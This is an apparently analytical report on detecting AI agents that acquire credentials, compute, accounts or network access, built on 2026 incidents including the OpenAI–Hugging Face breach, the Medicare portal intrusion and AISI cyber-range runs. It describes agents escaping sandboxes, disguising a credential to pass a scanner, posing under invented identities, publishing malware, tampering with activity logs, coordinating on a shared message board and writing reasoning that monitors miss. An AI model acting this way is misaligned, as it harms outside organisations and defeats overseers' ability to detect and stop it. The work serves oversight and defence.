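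Even sincere doubt that the target was real would not have justified going ahead. In another rerun, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that the target was real, and its estimate was 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 to 2% or less. At 5%, pausing is worthwhile if a real attack would be more than 19 times as bad as a needless interruption, which it obviously would be.

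Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake as the monitor. In July the company wrote that Claude believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that claim, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning.

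In another incident, an internal research model broke into an outside company's system. The offline monitor would have flagged the run, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or their results, and Anthropic suggests that the harm may be hard to recognize from the transcript alone. The same monitor missed Mythos 5 even with the reasoning included.

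### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

A more basic objection is that a model's written reasoning may not contain its real reason, though Mythos 5 did write down the thought that mattered. The best-known source for this objection is "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' work, among others, for the point that chains of thought don't fully record how a model reached its answer.

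*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) shows how training can produce such omissions. It compares control models with models trained on a reward that differed from what the task asked for. The misaligned models exploited the faulty reward in at least 59% of runs on coding and at least 93% on two other kinds of task, compared with an average of 5% for the controls. The monitor's biggest failures were misses, in which the model exploited the reward while its reasoning seemed to follow the intended task. The highest g-mean² was 0.34. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two versions of the score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, since even a strong monitor can't find what the reasoning leaves out.

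In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra that its flagship model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In ordinary conditions, most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out evidence the monitor needed, and much of the gap closed when Astra wrote more. Astra also sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when OpenAI told it to.

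Astra also has more control over what its reasoning looks like. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. UK AI Security Institute evaluations cited in the system card suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning.

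Some of the concern is about the design of future models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. These models run information through the same layers several times before writing the next word, so they can do more computation between words. The experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the new architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

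### The defenders' reply

Supporters of reasoning monitors accept most of this evidence but deny that it defeats their case. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision, and monitorable if a reader can detect misbehaviour from it. An unfaithful chain of thought can still be monitorable if, for example, it leaves out a great deal but mentions the plan to steal a key. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as the more concrete standard and proposes ways to track two aspects of it, legibility and coverage, that need few resources. Korbak and colleagues add that tests of faithfulness typically use simple question answering, and don't separate cases where a model needed to write out its reasoning from cases where it only tended to do so.

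OpenAI gives a similar reply for Astra. Its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. That is fairly reassuring about elaborate plots but less so about acquisitions, since looking for a password needs no written reasoning.

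People also disagree about how long the method will last. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job developers now give it. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the system card does not specify the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2025 paper, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

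The evidence supports using an agent's written reasons to raise suspicion much more than it supports using them to remove it. Suppose that 1% of runs are bad, and that the agent admits to a bad plan in 60% of the bad runs and appears to do so in 1% of the good ones. An apparent admission raises the probability that a run is bad from 1% to about 38%. Innocent-looking reasoning lowers it from 1% to only about 0.4%, and the Mythos 5 case shows that even this reduction may be unjustified.

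A developer could therefore score each run twice, once with the chain of thought and once without, and respond to the higher score. This would catch Mythos 5 by its actions and the research model by its own words. But every run would have a second chance of raising a false alarm, and the position would lose much of its appeal, which was that a good reason could excuse a routine act. In the failing-test example, the agent that wrote only about memory would still set off any alert on searching for keys. The reviewer would need another reason to clear it, such as the engineer having allowed it to look.

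## The case for checking authorisation and whole sequences of actions

Some security specialists would make permission the main test, ahead of what the agent acquired or why. In the failing-test example, a reviewer could close the alert without reading the agent's reasons if the engineer had told it to look for a cloud key, while a good reason would make little difference if the engineer had forbidden the search. Where they can, these specialists would also block unpermitted acquisitions, which is safer than waiting to detect them.

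Permission is easier to check than motive, because the operator can write down what the agent is allowed to do before the run and compare that with the log afterwards. Checking permission can also catch unauthorised actions by agents with harmless aims. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system so it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo.

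A trigger on money, credentials or compute would have detected nothing here, and the assistant was only trying to get its user into a class. The user's approval wouldn't have been enough either, since the waiting list belonged to the gym. An agent may need permission both from the person who sets the task and from whoever owns the system it acts on.

### Making the acquisition impossible

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that gives each user or program only the permissions its task needs. Williams (2026), in *An AI Didn't Get Jailbroken. It Got Resourceful*, applies a strict version to agents. Williams would treat every agent as untrusted, even one doing exactly what it was told, and would separate what a model can reason about from what it can access. A model could then know a great deal about a company's customer database but have no password or network connection to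 it.

In practice this often involves a broker, a program that stands between the agent and the systems it uses. Suppose the agent with the failing test asks its broker for a larger machine. If the task allows one, the broker issues a key that works only for that machine and expires after, say, an hour. The project's files contain no general cloud key for the agent to find. The network blocks every address the task doesn't need, so the agent can't load another provider's sign-up page. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber would put such limits in the systems the agent connects to and not only in its instructions, since an agent without permission to delete a company's data can't delete it whatever the prompt says.

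A tripwire is still useful under least privilege. When the network refuses the connection to the other provider, the logged refusal shows that the agent tried to go beyond what somebody had decided to allow, whereas a successful connection on an open network shows much less. The barrier may also fail. In the July breach of Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet. Borah's *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) adds that the sandbox had only one permitted network path, to a program that stored copies of open-source software, and that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that program. The models were therefore confined except for one path, and they got out through it. Williams accepts that no set of controls can close every path, but seems wrong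 to describe OpenAI's systems before the breach as having no cage at all.

A spending cap is a similar restriction on money. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, says that once OpenAI had removed the models' behavioural safeguards, it should have relied more heavily on controls such as resource limits and automatic termination when an agent crosses a preset boundary. A cap blocks payments above the limit, whereas a billing alert only sends a message that somebody has to read. But a $50 cap doesn't stop an agent from renting a $5 machine without permission, and 200 agents with $50 each can spend $10,000 between them. Compute that an agent gets with a stolen key or a free trial doesn't count towards its cap at all, because somebody else is paying. A tripwire would have to cover all of these cases.

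An approval step holds an action until a person agrees to it. Cragg would require one for anything irreversible, including payments, changes to access and messages to outsiders. This works for requests that nobody foresaw, since the person can judge each one as it comes, but it depends on an accurate description of the action and a reviewer with time to read it. In the failing-test example, the form for requesting a larger machine was an approval step. The agent got no answer and carried on, so the step also needed a tripwire to detect an agent that acts without waiting.

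### Permitted steps with an unpermitted result

An allowlist is a list of permitted actions, and the software that enforces it refuses everything else. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes the main objection to relying on one in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026). He wrote it on the day OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident. He argues that an allowlist "would have happily approved every single step the model took here", because the attack was in the sequence of steps as a whole.

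The failing test shows how this can happen. Suppose the allowlist lets the agent read the project's files, run scripts and connect to the company's usual cloud provider. The agent finds a key that a colleague carelessly left in a settings file, then writes and runs a script that uses the key to request a machine from the provider. The allowlist permits every step, but the agent now has a machine that nobody approved.

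Whether Mogull is right about the July breach depends on how broadly the list is worded. An entry such as "send requests to the package store" would cover both an ordinary download and an attack on the store. But the models then used stolen credentials on another company's servers, which a list would be unlikely to permit explicitly. Borah, writing for the same organisation a week later, argues that each stage was a separate action that a checkpoint could have intercepted, and that OpenAI had nothing in place to stop the chain partway.

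"Every single step" is therefore probably too strong, but Mogull's narrower point holds. A list can only specify misuse that its writer foresaw, and these models found routes that nobody had foreseen. Borah agrees that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside address each look ordinary alone, and wants operators to monitor the whole chain as well as check each action. Mogull also asks for least privilege and strict limits on outgoing traffic. He objects to controls that approve or deny single steps without checking what the steps do together.

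### How OpenAI came to monitor trajectories

A trajectory monitor judges each new action in the context of the whole run so far. When an agent opens a cloud account, a monitor that sees only this action has little evidence for judging whether it is suspicious, because developers open such accounts every day. A trajectory monitor would also see that the agent had asked for a machine, received no answer and then searched for a key.

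OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the best-documented case of a company adding such a monitor. The case involves an internal model that could work on one problem for a very long time and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a sandbox restriction, but this one often kept trying.

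In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and opened a public submission. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

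OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it and used its method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. Nobody could undo the leak, although it seems to have done little damage.

The case shows that permission can be hard to check. The model had written instructions to post on GitHub, but they came from the contest and contradicted OpenAI's. A monitor has to check whose instructions the agent is following, and it shouldn't treat a page the agent reads while working as overruling the operator.

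In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to recover these solutions from the servers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

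OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like these. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, having found that its models forgot them more as a run went on. It also added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

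OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But it published no counts or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so this is fairly weak evidence about how well the monitor works.

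One of the misses is close to what an acquisition tripwire is meant to catch. The model found that a machine it had been using was gone. It began logging in to the same employee's other machines, then tried and failed to log in to colleagues' machines. OpenAI says the model had no good reason to do so. A simple rule against connecting to another employee's machine would have fired. In another miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

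OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still tuning it to interrupt people less. The report covers only the internal use of this one model. The day after the report, OpenAI confirmed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach.

### The Medicare portal

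In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a website of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. Early on 19 June it turned to Medicare's statistics portal.

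Anyone can use the portal to request published figures. The agent found a way to make the server carry out other instructions through the same public interface, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed the files on the server, and created a small test file and read it back. It obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the data were aggregate statistics.

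A tripwire on credentials would not have fired, because the agent never needed a credential. Its goal was harmless. An allowlist of web addresses for its task could easily have included a government statistics site. The clearest warning was that the agent had already failed to get restricted data from one public body when it tried another.

OpenAI noticed only in August, during a review of billions of past runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Zack Korman of the security firm Embroidery told ITPro, speaking about the year's incidents, that OpenAI had all the logs and still didn't catch any of this. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that fires if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae, he credited this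 alarm for a warning that reached the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another improper access. That is much faster than 83 days, but in that case too the agent had already got in.

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review of the incident and accepted its 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings. There is therefore no official public account of which control should have stopped the agent.

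### Refusal followed by another attempt

Chetan Arora, who researches software and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that, in the Medicare case, a monitor should have raised an alarm when the agent met a refusal and then looked for another way in. An operator can set this alarm without a theory of which resources are dangerous or access to the agent's reasoning. An operator can also learn from a refusal where someone else has set a boundary, even if the operator never thought to write one down.

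OpenAI's long-running model fits the pattern twice, when it looked for a way out of the sandbox and when it disguised the credential. But all these examples come from runs that went wrong. Harmless agents run into refusals too, and none of these sources reports how often they then try another way. For example, an agent that can't open a paywalled journal article may find a free copy on the author's website, which most people would call good research.

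A workable version of the rule probably needs three conditions. First, a control must have refused the agent access; an outage doesn't count. Second, the agent must then try to get the same thing or a close substitute. Third, it must use a route that the owner hasn't opened to it, such as another person's login or a server flaw. Using the free copy of the article wouldn't trigger the rule, because its author posted it for anyone to read. The Medicare portal case clearly meets the third condition. The first two are less certain because public accounts of the agent's first attempt differ. Information Age writes only that it was unsuccessful, while Infobae reports that the agent asked for certain data and was refused.

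Some acquisitions would get past even a well-written rule. In the failing-test example, the form requesting the larger machine went unanswered. Since nobody had refused the request, the search for a key would not count as a second attempt. Arora also warns that monitors tend to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. If one agent is refused and another tries the new route, a monitor that follows each agent separately records one ordinary failure and one ordinary request. This is a practical concern because hundreds of agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach. To catch such coordination, the operator would have to record refusals for the whole group.

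The records also have to be reliable. Arora cites the finding that about one in five of the agents involved in that breach had tried to tamper with their own activity records. Cragg proposes logging every action where the agent can't alter the record, and checking results against that log, never against the agent's own summary. Without such a log, an agent could delete the record of the refusal and leave only the second attempt.

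### Who draws the boundary

Arora warns more generally that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He uses the term "delegated-autonomy boundary" for the point at which an agent exceeds its delegated authority. If an organisation never specifies that point, its monitors can check the agent's actions only against a vague sense of good behaviour.

Official guidance has started to call for this. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of an Australian government standard, requires agencies to assign responsibilities for their agents and make a human accountable for the agents' decisions. It suggests, but doesn't require, that they define which actions and decisions each agent is responsible for. In *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects that after an incident,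 regulators, litigants, insurers and others will ask under whose authority an agent acted and what permissions it had.

A boundary for the failing test could be quite short. The agent may use machines up to a certain size and the credentials it received at the start, may not open accounts, and must stop if it needs anything else. Opening the new account clearly breaches these terms. It is less clear whether searching for a key does, because the agent hasn't used a new credential so far, and the engineer would have to decide. Somebody also has to choose whether actions the terms don't mention are allowed. If they aren't, the agent will keep stopping for harmless things that nobody thought to list. But allowing them would mean that the engineer's original instruction permitted everything the agent did, since it mentioned neither keys nor accounts.

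Boundaries also go out of date. Arora describes agents that gradually gain tools and access while nobody reassesses whether the original task still justifies them. Somebody approved each addition, so a check on authorisation finds nothing wrong. Reviewers could catch this by regularly checking which permissions an agent hasn't used lately and removing them.

An agent that uses an authorised tool for an unintended purpose is harder to deal with, and Arora also lists this among the things monitors miss. Williams wants authorisation to depend on what an agent is trying to do instead of on who is asking. For example, an evaluation agent would be allowed to search public lists of known security flaws, but never to exploit a live database. This would be a much better boundary than a list of tools. But the same tool and the same network connection can serve either purpose, so a monitor that enforces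 the rule has to judge the agent's motive, which a check on permission was supposed to make unnecessary.

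## Do acquisitions come early enough to warn? Evidence from the incidents of 2026

A tripwire is only useful if it fires while somebody can still act on it. Lead time is the time between when a trigger fires, or could have fired, and the harm. In the summer of 2026, three organisations published enough about their own incidents for outsiders to estimate the lead time. All the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where the testers had told the models to break into something and had switched off some of the safeguards ordinary users' models have.

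### Invented identities at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 runs between them. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

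The agents already had internet access, which AISI had given them for downloading tools, but they acquired identities. In the worst run, Mythos 5 found an open-source project on GitHub, seems to have wrongly connected it with its task, and decided to get malicious code into it. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent created a GitHub account and submitted the code for approval, then created a second account and posed as another person to endorse the submission. It also emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names. A summary of the run on the page of Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, also mentions an email service that needed no account, a proxy service and Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

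On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, which the agent was using to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious submission. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

By then an outsider had publicly warned that the code contained malware. The agent was evidently still running, as it denied this and used its second account to support the denial. A maintainer refused the code. Someone else ran a piece of the agent's code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

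The alarm was a kind of acquisition alarm, because Tor gave the agent a new route onto GitHub. It fired roughly three days after the first unsanctioned actions. AISI's monitoring was for general security and wasn't designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

A rule on outside accounts would have fired earlier, because GitHub accepts submissions only from account holders. It is unclear how much earlier, because the published timeline of the worst run covers 34.5 hours but AISI's post doesn't give the time of each registration. An agent can register an account and use it a few minutes later, so a person who read the alert after half an hour might have found the malicious code already submitted. A rule that held the registration until somebody approved it would have avoided this problem. Even a slow alert would probably have come before some of the later steps, since the false endorsement and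 the emails each needed another identity or address.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Agents in later runs found and used these, so they didn't have to register anything themselves. A rule that fired only on registration would have missed these later agents, so it would also have to cover the use of any account that AISI had not issued.

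### A phone number, an email address and a package

No alarm fired at Anthropic. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its past evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

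The run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package has the clearest chain of acquisitions. The agent needed a PyPI account to upload the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free phone number service but didn't find one. It then tried several ways to get money for a number, all of which failed. Finally, it found a free email provider that wasn't blocked, registered with PyPI and uploaded the package.

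Anthropic's disclosure doesn't give times for these steps, so the lead time can only be counted in steps. A rule on attempts to get a phone number or money would have fired before the agent had an email address, a PyPI account or a published package. A rule that counted only successful acquisitions would have fired later, at the email address, because the agent never got the phone number or the money. IST's definition covers these failed attempts because it includes the word "seek".

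The attempt to raise money would also have been an unusually clear signal. An agent has almost no reason to pay for anything in a capture-the-flag exercise, so a rule on payments would rarely interrupt a harmless run. Looking for a free email provider is more ambiguous, although the agent shouldn't have been able to reach one in this test.

PyPI's security systems removed the package about an hour after it became public, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The agent obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its infrastructure. An acquisition trigger that first fired when the agent obtained those credentials would have fired after the harm to the company had begun, but in time to prevent some of it.

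In the other two incidents there was less to detect beforehand. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In both cases the first gains Anthropic describes came from the victims' own systems, so a tripwire on credentials would have fired during the break-in. A limit on how many outside machines an agent may contact would have given some warning in the second case, but that is a rule about network behaviour, since scanning alone doesn't give the agent a new resource.

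In all six runs, a simpler rule would have exposed the misconfiguration the first time an agent got through: an alarm on any successful outside connection, like the one OpenAI now uses for training. The agents hadn't strictly acquired network access, because the connection had been open from the start, but this hardly matters to the operator, since nobody had meant to provide it.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic learned of it. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months, and once the company looked, it took one day to find transcripts suggesting internet access and two days to identify all three incidents.

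### What OpenAI's agents gained before they reached Hugging Face

Of these incidents, only the Hugging Face breach has a public timeline precise enough to give lead times in hours. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The sandbox's only permitted network path led to an internal package store. Since May, agents in training had also been using this store to leave one another messages, which OpenAI had not intended.

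The table below takes its events from the dated list at the end of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The last column shows the time from each event to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when agents first obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's production servers.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained | Time before or after the first Hugging Face secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Administrator rights over OpenAI's package store | 14 days 8 hours before |
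| 8 July, 00:06 | Access to the public internet | 3 days 5 hours before |
| 9 July, 08:30 | The ability to run code on an outside customer's rented machine | 44 hours before |
| 9 July, 18:14 | A login for an outside storage service | 34 hours before |
| 10 July, 09:41 | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, with permission to write to the platform | 19 hours before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Secrets from a Hugging Face production server | – |
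| 11 July, 16:07 | The ability to run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 hours after |
| 11 July, 20:18 | A key to Hugging Face's private company network | 16 hours after |

The agents gained internet access first, then outside compute, then most of the outside credentials. Each gain made the next one easier. They found the storage login and the 14 user credentials on public web pages, which they couldn't have reached without the internet. They used the rented machine as a base for their later work inside Hugging Face. The machine ran at Modal, a cloud provider, and belonged to one of its customers. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct its first account of who was behind it, and that the customer is still unknown.

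Hugging Face's own reconstruction broadly agrees with these times. skybrian's forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying it recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The company says the agents were inside its infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. By OpenAI's times, the first 50 hours or so of the recovered activity came before any production secret leaked.

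OpenAI's list includes an even earlier sign. OpenAI had rebuilt the package store on 6 July, and at 12:56 that day agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through it. All three attempts failed, and agents first succeeded 35 hours later. A rule on failed attempts would have fired more than four and a half days before the Hugging Face secrets leaked, but three such failures could easily come from software looking for an update.

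### Alarms that fired early

OpenAI's systems raised two relevant alarms well before the breach, although readers could infer from the table that the company had no acquisition tripwire.

On 27 June, within about a day of agents gaining administrator rights over the package store, a monitoring tool detected an agent checking many machines in the research environment for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the store as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

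The second alarm came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the store late the previous evening. This time responders found an unauthorised administrator-level user and treated it as a security incident. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and replaced the store with a rebuilt one. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet by another route.

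Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but the agents then rebuilt their message board through a completely different mechanism. OpenAI's report adds that the leaders responsible for detection and response had not understood what the message board meant. Bostrom's worry about managers who switch a system back on after a token fix only partly fits this case, because OpenAI's repair was real. However, it closed only one route and left the agents with the same impossible tasks and the same shared store.

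OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", which seems right. The 27 June alarm gave OpenAI two weeks' warning. A rule that paused any run whose agents had gained administrator rights, or had used the package store to reach other systems, would probably have stopped the evaluation that day. Instead, OpenAI left the response to the judgement of whoever was on call, and they could easily explain an agent probing machines as part of a hacking test.

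### From break-in to attribution

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says Hugging Face reports cutting the intruders off on 13 July, a little over two days after the first secrets leaked. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but could not say whose it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

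OpenAI's next alarm came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned a different problem. Agents were gaining privileges inside OpenAI's own systems, and a monitoring tool detected unusual requests linked to the package store's identities. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had put in the outside storage account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. This is how OpenAI found out, nine days after the first secrets leaked, that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

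The events of 19 July also show that an agent can use up the lead time while people investigate. The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents stole more credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. At 15:59, they gained full control of an underlying machine. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

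OpenAI has since tightened its rules for alerts from its reasoning monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a detection, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A one-hour limit would have stopped the agents on 19 July well before they read the secrets, but it would be too slow for some other acquisitions.

### One agent acquires and hundreds use it

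Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. They had to rely heavily on AI systems to read this material, so their figures are approximate. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of these later took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total.

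The agents shared almost everything they gained. On 10 July, one agent found the 14 user credentials and posted them on the board. The next morning, the same agent worked out how to get data out of a Hugging Face server. After another agent reproduced this, hundreds dropped other projects and joined in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

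Sharing credentials between agents shortens the useful lead time. According to OpenAI's list, the first leak of Hugging Face secrets came at 04:38 on 11 July, and the post that shared live credentials came at 05:04. During those 26 minutes, stopping only the agent that had obtained the secrets might have been enough. After that, stopping it would have made little difference, because every other agent on the board could use the credentials. By the time somebody acts on an alert, the operator may need to stop the whole group and cancel the credential.

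What an agent acquires can also outlast its run. The agents that took over the package store on 19 July came from a different model and a separate run. In the store's cache, they had found a signing key and the code for using it, both left by agents in the earlier incident, and they used these to make themselves administrators again. Later agents at AISI similarly picked up an earlier agent's GitHub accounts. In both cases the second group got its resources quickly and with little effort, so a trigger would have had less time to work than it had with the first group.

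### When the acquisition is itself the harm

The table compares the incidents by their earliest useful trigger and how long that trigger would have left before somebody outside the test was affected. It counts getting into another organisation's systems as harm, even if the agent changed nothing there.

| Incident | Earliest acquisition or attempt | First harm or attempted harm to outsiders | Lead time | What led to discovery |
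|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, worst run | A GitHub account under an invented identity | Malicious code submitted to a real project | Unknown, possibly minutes | Alarm on Tor traffic |
| Anthropic, Python package | Search for a phone number, then for money | Package installed on real systems | Several steps, no times published | Review of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, other two incidents | Credentials or access taken from the victim | The same event | None | Review of old transcripts |
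| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internet access on 8 July | Code run on an outside customer's machine on 9 July | 32 hours | Hugging Face's own detection, then an OpenAI alarm on other activity |

The row for OpenAI gives 32 hours, although the agents reached the internet more than three days before the first Hugging Face secrets leaked. The figure is shorter because of the break-in at Modal's customer on 9 July. From OpenAI's point of view, that break-in gave the agents compute that they later used against Hugging Face. But it was already an attack on the customer, so a tripwire on outside compute would have fired too late to protect the customer. A tripwire on credentials would have done slightly better, because agents posted a key for the customer's application on their message board at 03:32, five hours before any of them ran code in that application.

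The same is true of most credentials in these incidents. When an agent takes a key from one company's server, that company has already been breached, but the next company hasn't. In the failing-test example, taking a key that a colleague left in the project's files would be a milder case. Whether an acquisition comes early depends on whose loss the operator is trying to prevent. An operator that cares only about its most important systems can treat a stolen password as a warning, but for the password's owner the theft is already a loss.

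Acquiring money, accounts and network access fits the idea of a warning much better. Nobody is hurt when an agent signs up for a free email address or looks for a way to pay for a phone number. In the package case and at AISI, the agents took these steps before the attempted harm, and they couldn't have skipped all of them. PyPI and GitHub both require an account, so registering with either is close to an indicator in Patton's strict sense.

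### Where hindsight helps the trigger

Readers can identify the acquisition that mattered in each incident because they know how it ended, but someone writing the rule in advance would have had to pick it out from everything else the agents were doing.

AISI had given its agents open internet access so that they could fetch tools. Many such tools are on GitHub, so a monitor would have learned almost nothing from a connection to the site. It would have learned more from a new GitHub account, but someone would first have had to expect an agent to open one. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. It says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

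OpenAI's agents had already gone through a similar sequence once without causing a comparable breach. On 26 May, agents in a separate run found six Hugging Face users' credentials on public pages and used them to create a repository. They then set up a small program on Hugging Face's machines to relay their web traffic. The relay was working just over an hour after their first request for Hugging Face files. OpenAI has no evidence that this run was connected with the July breach. The agents used other people's credentials without permission, so a tripwire on credentials would have fired in May. That alert would count as a false alarm only if the tripwire was meant to predict a serious intrusion, since none followed from that run.

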